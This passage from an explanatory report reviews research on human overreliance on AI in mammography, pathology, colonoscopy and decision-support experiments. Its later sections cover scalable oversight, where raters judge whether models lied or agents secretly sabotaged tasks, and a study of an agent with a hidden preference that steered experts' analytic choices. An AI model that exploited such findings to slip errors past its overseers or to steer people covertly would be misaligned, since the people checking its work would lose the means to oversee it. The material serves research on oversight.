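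The shift of attention that causes these misses is also part of how the software helps. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists using AI spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less looking at the rest of the breast. They were also more accurate with AI, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society that published the study.

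Having a second reader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, reproduced that arrangement in Sweden, with a discussion whenever either reader saw something suspicious. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23 out of 379. But false alarms among 379 healthy women fell from 124 to 53, and reading time fell by 38%. Both readers saw the same AI output, so a single AI error could mislead them both. Half the women had cancer, though, which made the radiologists far more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where cancer is rare. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram to match the average radiologist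 in ordinary screening, so using the AI brought the radiologists' level of suspicion closer to normal.

### The pathology experiment

An AI can also improve experts' average accuracy while leading them to reverse correct decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images, they had only ten seconds.

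Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in practice, the important question is often whether the figure is above 25%, the level that one type of genetic test requires. If a pathologist puts a sample above that level when it is really below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of 560 assessments. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7% of all assessments. Estimates can improve without decisions improving, because an estimate that moves from 60% to 50% may become much more accurate without changing the decision, while one that moves from 27% to 23% changes it.

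The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not the share of AI errors that got past the experts. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the assessments, or 140, the 38 reversals would be 27% of its errors. Some reversals may not have been caused by the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers and no group repeated the task without AI help.

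There were 19 reversals with time pressure and 19 without it. But time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt most confident while using it followed it most closely.

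Training in how AI works does not reliably protect doctors from bad AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions on six written cases. Those who got deliberately wrong suggestions on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who got no deliberately wrong suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped a little, as a lesson did for Skitka's students. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same bad advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

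### What AI adds in real screening

These experiments included unusually many AI errors, so they can't show whether patients do better or worse overall with AI. The strongest evidence on patient outcomes is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

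With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5% of known cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

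Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. They succeeded narrowly, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

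The evidence for the extra detection is stronger, but the value of that detection is uncertain. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI led to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after those two years or not at all. Finding a slow-growing tumour years early may save a life, or it may lead to surgery for a tumour that would never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

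In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI varies more from one setting to another. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, but Zhou's own unit at Stanford found no benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals also found an increase, among doctors of all skill levels. The American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against the software, because it was unclear whether finding more adenomas this way prevents cancer. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, doctors with AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a mostly harmless kind, adding laboratory costs and worry without preventing cancer.

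### How a team can find more and catch less

MASAI measured the radiologists and the AI together, so it doesn't show how often radiologists found cancers that the AI did not mark. Radiologists may have become worse at finding these cancers while the screening programme improved overall.

Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI marks 800 of the tumours. The table uses the rates Taib and colleagues measured for the unmarked cancers. For the marked ones, it uses an assumed rise in a reader's detection rate from 75% without the mark to 95% with it.

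| | Found among 800 marked cancers | Found among 200 unmarked cancers | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 600 | 142 | 742 |
| Radiologist with AI | 760 | 78 | 838 |

The radiologist and the AI together find 96 more cancers, even though the radiologist now catches 39% of the cancers the AI misses, down from 71%. The AI marks four times as many cancers as it misses, so the 20-percentage-point gain in detection on marked cancers outweighs the 32-point loss on missed ones.

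With these rates, AI helps as long as it marks more than about 62% of cancers. If a change to the X-ray machine cut that share to 50%, the radiologist would find 670 cancers with the AI and 730 without it. The radiologist would struggle to notice the change after getting used to a system that rarely missed anything. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that software updates can also change an AI's performance. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

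A similar calculation applies to colonoscopy. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, and having used it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients than before as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of procedures. But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some trials may have compared AI with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. If that explained 6 of the 8 points, the real gain would be 2, and the clinic would need AI in 75% of procedures to match its original detection rate. Zhou considers it hard to tell whether this happened without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

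So a decline in unaided skill isn't by itself a reason to reject AI. It matters most where the software is sometimes unavailable or its errors are dangerous.

### Practice without AI, and who would pay

Experts responding to the Polish study called for doctors to practise regularly without AI, according to The Decoder. No hospital or vendor appears to have made this compulsory, whereas airlines must put their pilots through regular simulator checks. The profession has mostly offered guidance. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias can weaken a reader's oversight.

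Some hospitals already measure what their doctors find. Zhou's unit at Stanford tracks each endoscopist's detection rate and inspection time and works with those who score low. The unit also tried detection software for three months. Its doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep it. A hospital that collects its own figures can turn down software that doesn't help.

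Sánchez proposes that departments using AI also audit their doctors' unaided work, but admits that nobody knows how often they should. Auditing individual doctors by their detection rates is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and another 820 from after it. At 14 a month, the second set alone would take one doctor almost five years. A hospital could pool its doctors' results, but these wouldn't show which doctors had got worse.

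Doctors can practise without AI by simply leaving the software off, but this puts patients at risk, whereas a pilot practising in a simulator endangers no passengers. Suppose a clinic does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and turns AI off for one in ten. If AI adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate, about 40 patients a year will go home with adenomas that the doctor would have found with it. Many of those adenomas would be small and harmless, but few patients would volunteer for a colonoscopy without AI.

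For mammograms, the obvious substitute is a test on old images with known outcomes, including cancers that the AI missed. Sixty images at 30 seconds each take half an hour, so a department could test 20 radiologists twice a year in 20 hours of their time, plus the work of preparing the images. In MASAI, the AI group needed more than 45,000 fewer readings than the standard group over about 20 months, which would save about 375 hours at the same pace. A screening service could therefore run the tests in a small part of the time that AI saves. Recorded colonoscopies could be used similarly, though watching a video doesn't give doctors practice in steering the camera.

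In medicine, the temptation is more to save labour than to make the work pleasant. Pedersen and colleagues report that some endoscopists found polyp software's sound alerts disturbing and that its false boxes could be tiring. Safety and speed conflict more directly in mammography. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to prioritise reducing missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false mark. But a more sensitive system usually marks more, and readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Vendors whose customers are short of radiologists therefore have some reason to limit the number of marks.

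Vendors also have little reason to pay for unaided practice. Hospitals buy the software for how well doctors perform while using it, and doctors whose unaided skills have declined depend on it more. There is no evidence that any vendor has acted on this motive. Hospitals have their own reason to maintain doctors' skills, since they may be held responsible for the cancers their doctors miss. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to an article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and not to accept one only because the AI made it.

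## Experiments that make people think before they see the AI's answer

Some designs make people work out their own answer before they see the AI's, or at least slow them down, whereas a doctor who writes down why they accepted an AI's recommendation has already seen it. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. These designs deliberately make a product less comfortable to use, so an experiment can measure how many more errors people catch and how much they mind the discomfort.

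### Taking the carbohydrates off the plate

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the most direct test of this trade-off. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each worker looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list.

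A simulated AI helped them. It identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. The researchers compared six designs:

| Design | What the worker saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestions at once, with the ingredients it had recognised and figures for carbohydrates and flavour |
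| Uncertainty | The same, plus a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure |
| Ask for advice (forcing) | The suggestions only after clicking a button |
| Decide first (forcing) | The suggestions only after giving an answer, which the worker could then change |
| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, then the suggestions |

Each worker answered 12 scored questions per design, and the AI was wrong on three of them. The analysis covers 199 people and excludes 49 others who chose an ingredient that wasn't on the plate in more than 55% of their answers.

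| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Plain AI designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that workers corrected. But workers without any AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. The result was also weaker for the full answer, which required the right replacement too. Workers followed the AI's wrong full answer 30% of the time with the plain designs and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

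Overall accuracy barely changed, so workers with forcing must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that they chose the correct ingredient on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for the plain designs. Forcing therefore raised the false rejection rate by about 5 percentage points and the correction rate by 19. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The 5-point figure is rough and may be due to chance. An employer might also accept the loss if the AI's errors were much more harmful than false rejections.

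The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than simply waiting.

### How much the workers minded

After each set of questions, workers rated the system from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.91 for the plain designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant. Workers found the task equally difficult with both kinds of design, but they found the forcing designs more complex (2.95, against 2.64). They liked having no AI least, at 3.13.

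Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless report a trade-off, because workers who gave lower ratings for trust and preference corrected more of the AI's errors. These workers may have disliked the designs that made them think. But they gave their ratings after answering the questions, so they may instead have trusted the AI less because they had noticed its errors, such as overlooking a pile of rice. In that case, the low ratings would be a sign of calibrated trust, and removing the friction wouldn't necessarily raise them.

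The researchers also split the workers by Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

| Workers | Design | Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | Trust | Would use frequently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy thinking more | Plain | 8% | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| Enjoy thinking more | Forcing | 29% | 3.56 | 3.44 |
| Enjoy thinking less | Plain | 9% | 3.93 | 3.73 |
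| Enjoy thinking less | Forcing | 26% | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Oddly, only the people who enjoy thinking gave the forcing designs lower ratings. With the plain designs, they followed 77% of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient, so they can't have resented forcing for telling them to do what they already did. The paper concludes that forcing benefited them more than other workers. That holds for the full answer, where forcing raised their score on the AI's errors from 2% to 11% and the other group's from 3% to about 6%. For the choice of ingredient, the two groups gained about the same.

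These ratings probably understate how much a paying customer would mind. Participants spent 15 minutes on average, were paid $2.50, and couldn't switch to a rival product. A 30-second wait is a small nuisance in a session that short, but for a clerk who gets 100 recommendations a day, it adds up to 50 minutes, or $42.50 at $51 an hour. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer should be easier to sell, since it adds little work when they would have formed an opinion anyway. Buçinca and colleagues also expected users to resist forcing, and suggested using it only in the small share of cases where it would help most.

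### Forcing with language models

When a language model writes a long document, the user can't easily guess the answer first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested exercises based on the model's plan in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft produced by a model. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake that carried over into the draft. One group took a short quiz on the plan's assumptions. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

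People who took the quiz accepted the faulty drafts significantly less often than those who did the what-if exercise. But no group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise, so the paper's claim that the quiz "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than this comparison supports.

The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with its raw figures. In the adjusted results, people given the quiz had 55% lower odds of judging a draft correctly than people given no exercise. The ranking of all four groups is the reverse of the raw ranking, and faulty drafts appear easier to judge, whereas in the raw figures they appear harder. These reversals would occur if the analysis had accidentally modelled the odds of a wrong judgement instead of a right one, in which case the quiz helped. Until someone settles this, the study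 is weak evidence either way.

Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, so at least one company that sells AI assistants is studying how to make its users think, though it may not put the exercises in its products.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* describes a clearer failure. In this 2024 experiment, people answered questions from a document, and some had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. Those who wrote first used less of the AI's text, but its invented facts still made their answers worse. Writing first seems to have made people use less of the AI's text overall, without helping them identify the false parts.

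Thinking more may not be enough if people lack the knowledge to recognise an error. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly concluded from its 2024 experiments that a lack of mental engagement may not be the only cause of overreliance.

### Medical training and checklists

Medical researchers had tested cognitive forcing without AI, with mixed results. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports on 145 medical students who took a 90-minute seminar on two common biases and how to counter them, and 46 who had the time for private study. In an exam about three weeks later, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis in cases that had one. In cases where the obvious diagnosis was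 wrong, 45% of each group found the correct, uncommon one.

This trial tested a lesson rather than a design that intervenes at the moment of decision, though it is often cited against forcing. The researchers also assigned students by rotation instead of at random, and could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Skitka's lesson for students in a flight simulator did reduce how often they followed wrong advice, by about that much.

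*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested an on-screen checklist, which is closer to a product. After each of ten cases, doctors and medical students had to answer whether they were sure, what was missing, what might support the opposite conclusion, and what the worst case would be. They solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for those without the checklist. They did not take significantly longer, which suggests that some of them clicked through it without considering the questions. About three quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

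In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful, even though it didn't help. The popularity of a forcing method therefore doesn't show whether it works. Other medical results are better. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to counter biases made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children.

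### When deciding first goes wrong

People in some jobs don't have time to decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues which suggests that people under time pressure may do better if they see the AI's advice immediately.

It also matters whether the AI can see the person's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which clinicians and a language model diagnosed the same patients. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A clinician who decides first and then gets the same list back may mistake it for independent confirmation. Chat assistants tend to agree with their users, so a designer who asks people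 to decide first should hide those answers from the model.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement in every case before seeing the model's. This would make clinicians think, and it would also give a hospital the initial judgements it needs to tell whether anyone had abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's answer.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence label takes a second to read, so it adds much less friction than cognitive forcing, and it could help people decide which answers to check. Buçinca's uncertainty design did no better than the plain explanation, but in other experiments labels strongly affected what people did.

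Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. For eight puzzles the labels were appropriate, with high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. For seven they were backwards, and for five the confidence was medium.

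Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with appropriate labels and by 2 points on those with backwards labels. With backwards labels, people who had been right were more likely to switch to a wrong answer if the AI gave it with high confidence, and people who had been wrong mostly rejected the right answer if the AI gave it with low confidence. Some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it doesn't show whether appropriate labels are better than none.

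The usefulness ratings are more worrying for the incentive argument. On a scale of 1 to 4, participants rated the AI's advice 2.48 on average when it was highly confident and 1.87 when it wasn't. Advice with appropriate confidence labels averaged 2.21, and advice with backwards labels averaged 2.09. Expressing high confidence raised the rating about five times as much as expressing appropriate confidence. A seller who tuned a product to such ratings would make it sound too confident and lower the catch rate, even without removing any warning or button. Customers who lost money on confident mistakes might eventually stop preferring confident advice, but these participants rated each answer immediately.

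Confidence scores can be nearly useless even when nobody has tampered with them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw two systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The team had already agreed on nitrogen and kept that answer.

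When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide between them worked about as well as choosing at random. Even so, the teams rarely gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, doing so in 1.7% of opportunities. They passed up a right answer from the AI in 3.9% of opportunities. Deciding first may have helped, but the players were experts at the task, and no team played without deciding first.

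Agreement from an AI system misled teams more than confidence did. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team's rate of missing the correct answer rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues found that highly skilled teams were especially prone to this.

A model can also express doubt in words. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", help reduce overreliance. But saying this before every answer doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. The wording, like a score, has to vary with the model's accuracy.

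General warnings have had some effect on the trust people report. In the skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 members of the British public judged 15 AI predictions after different introductions to the system. One introduction showed that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust in each prediction matched the system's performance. People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The study measured trust rather than reliance, so it can't show whether the warning would have led anyone to reject a wrong prediction.

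### Making the answer easier to check

Explanations can also help people catch errors. In five studies with 731 participants in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the theory behind this as a weighing of costs and benefits, in which explanations help if they are easy to understand.

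Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, an undetected error costs the user $40, and a check catches every error. A check then saves $2 on average, which is worth about 2 minutes and 20 seconds of the user's time at $51 an hour. If checking takes five minutes, a sensible user accepts the answer without checking it. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes five minutes to read does not. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, a check is worth only 40 cents, or 28 seconds. So as an AI gets more accurate, users will keep checking its explanations only if they become quicker to check.

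This may be why the explanations in the food experiment did so little. They gave figures for how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Those figures supported the AI's suggestion but did not show that the AI had overlooked the rice. A worker had to compare the photograph with the list of ingredients the AI had recognised to notice that, which is most of the work of doing the task alone. Radiologists have the same difficulty when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

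In Gor's tournaments, by contrast, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. A player can compare a quoted clue with the question in a few seconds. Microsoft's review likewise recommends explanations that focus on verification. But players also trusted explanations for superficial reasons, such as the presence of quotations, so a quoted clue could increase their trust even if it didn't support the answer.

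### Forcing people to think only about doubtful answers

Forcing helped people catch a larger share of the AI's errors in the food experiment, but it also seems to have made them reject more correct advice. Making people write first mainly reduced their use of the AI's text. Accurate confidence labels and explanations that are quick to check are more promising, because they can help people reject wrong answers and accept right ones. They also require less effort from the user, although nobody in these experiments had to choose between products or pay for one.

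A designer could combine them by making people wait, or decide first, only when the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. The table uses a 30-second wait and the rough rates from the food experiment, where people corrected 19 percentage points more errors but also lost 5 points more correct answers.

| Where people have to wait | Extra errors corrected | Extra correct answers lost | Time added |
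|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 recommendations | 9.5 | 47.5 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| The 100 doubtful ones | 5.7 | 3.5 | 50 minutes |
| 100 chosen at random | 1.0 | 4.8 | 50 minutes |

Waiting only on the doubtful recommendations keeps 60% of the extra corrections, takes a tenth of the time, and loses far fewer correct answers. If the confidence scores were useless, this would work no better than choosing at random which recommendations to wait on.

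The calculation assumes that people treat the other 900 recommendations as they did before. They might instead assume that an answer shown without a wait is safe, and stop looking for the 20 errors that remain. An employer could test this by planting a few known errors among those 900.

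## Raters and analysts checking AI work with AI help

AI companies pay people to judge their models' answers, then use those judgements to train and test the models. As the answers get longer and harder to check, many researchers want to give the raters an AI assistant, an approach they call scalable or amplified oversight. An assistant could make errors easier to find, but it could also lead raters to make the same errors as the model they are checking.

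*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. This is discouraging for oversight because AI has improved a great deal since 2023.

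### Two kinds of help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of assistant on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. Participants judged whether a model had lied in a conversation, whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task, or whether a plan was dangerous, and they also answered factual questions. The researchers hired 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and collected 35,613 judgements, three per question without help and three with each kind of assistant.

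Every question had a known answer. The researchers left out sets of questions that were too easy for a test model, because people have little to correct when a model is nearly always right. The models in the study were therefore wrong on more than a third of the questions, and the results may not apply to a system that is wrong on one in a hundred.

The first kind of help came from Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic. It proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose the final answer. Raters saw the proposals in random order and without the model's confidence in each, so that they wouldn't simply choose the one the model ranked highest.

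The second kind, from Google's Gemini, was meant to give people the parts of a question that the model was unsure about:

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It answers each one several times and treats the share of matching answers as its confidence.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which the rater can edit, and leaves the rest to the rater.
4. It then splits the unresolved parts further or combines everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

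### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

The table shows how often the most common answer from a question's three raters was right. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

| Raters | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three proposals from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
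| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Raters answered about 500 of these correctly on their own, but only about 280 with Sonnet's help. But its help gained them about 190 correct answers on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, even though raters corrected 40% fewer of its errors.

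The column for questions the model got wrong is close to a catch rate but slightly stricter, because a rater who rejected the model's wrong answer but gave a different wrong answer doesn't count as having caught the error. The researchers also scored the models on answers generated separately from the ones raters saw, so raters did not always see the error the study counted.

A rater who agrees with the model adds nothing for someone who already has the model's answer. Raters with Sonnet's help were right less often than Sonnet alone, which scored 65.3%. Raters with Gemini's help scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, a small gain for the work of three people.

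When a plan was detailed and unsafe, raters missed the danger 10.3% of the time on their own, 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's. They also approved more of the safe plans when they had help. A company might welcome fewer false alarms, but letting a dangerous plan through is usually the worse mistake.

### Why the help hid errors

Seeing several options did little to help raters notice that Sonnet's first choice was wrong. When the first choice was wrong and another proposal was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a proposal chose the right one on questions about lying, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred. Picking at random would have done better, since there were at most three proposals. The raters couldn't see which proposal was Sonnet's first choice, so its reasons may have persuaded them, or the same features of the question may have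 misled both the raters and Sonnet.

Gemini's method failed in a different way. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater nothing to answer. Raters mostly reviewed the model's work, which the method was supposed to avoid. A model that makes the same mistake five times in a row looks confident by this measure, so the method can hide the errors that most need a person's attention.

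Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions, based on legislation and medical sources, about when groups of people should be treated differently. Raters may have lacked the specialist knowledge that the models supplied. But Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on 300 questions that called for a web search, which the assistant couldn't do. Some unaided raters may have searched the web themselves. Without those 300 questions, Sonnet's help would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8.

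### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the group without help may have happened to include more careful people.

This is a particular problem for the dangerous plans. Just 11 people made all the unaided judgements on the 640 plans, about 175 each, while 21 people had Sonnet's help and 43 had Gemini's. Two or three unusually vigilant people among the 11 could explain much of the difference.

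The researchers also found two mistakes in their data that had distorted the comparison. The unaided group at first included older ratings, which gave it about seven raters per question on one dataset instead of three, and larger groups tend to vote more accurately. Their software had also discarded a quarter of the unaided answers on the culture questions because people typed them in an unexpected format. This second mistake accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions. The published figures correct both mistakes.

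Even so, the drop in corrections is large and appears with both kinds of help. A similar drop occurred in the NHS mammogram experiment, where the same readers worked with and without AI and found fewer of the unmarked cancers with it. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### Keeping a separate opinion

Unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's mistakes were also less correlated with the models' mistakes (0.41) than the two models' mistakes were with each other (0.60). A person's opinion can therefore add more than a second model's, even when the person is no more accurate.

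It is hard to know whether to believe the person or the model. The researchers tried several rules for choosing between them, across 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide, at 64%.

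A third person could also settle disagreements between the raters and Sonnet. Suppose this person picks the right side 70% of the time. Unaided raters and Sonnet were both right on 49.8% of questions, and exactly one of them was right on another 28.2%, so final accuracy would be 49.8 + 0.7 × 28.2, or 69.5%. If the raters had Sonnet's help first, there would be fewer disagreements, but final accuracy would be 67.1%, because more of the answers they shared with Sonnet would be wrong. With unaided raters, the third person has to be right more than 55% of the time for this arrangement to beat Sonnet alone.

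Assistants could also supply evidence without a conclusion. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest having raters decide before they see any advice. Both methods need testing on answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence, since a system that sends people only the cases the model is unsure about would never show them such answers.

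### Analysts whose agent had a hidden preference

Expert work also involves choosing between reasonable options when there is no answer key. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested how much an AI agent influences those choices. The lead author was in Anthropic's fellows programme, and the other two work for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

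The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*. Their task was to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend its advice service for farmers or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make:

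| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust the levels for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

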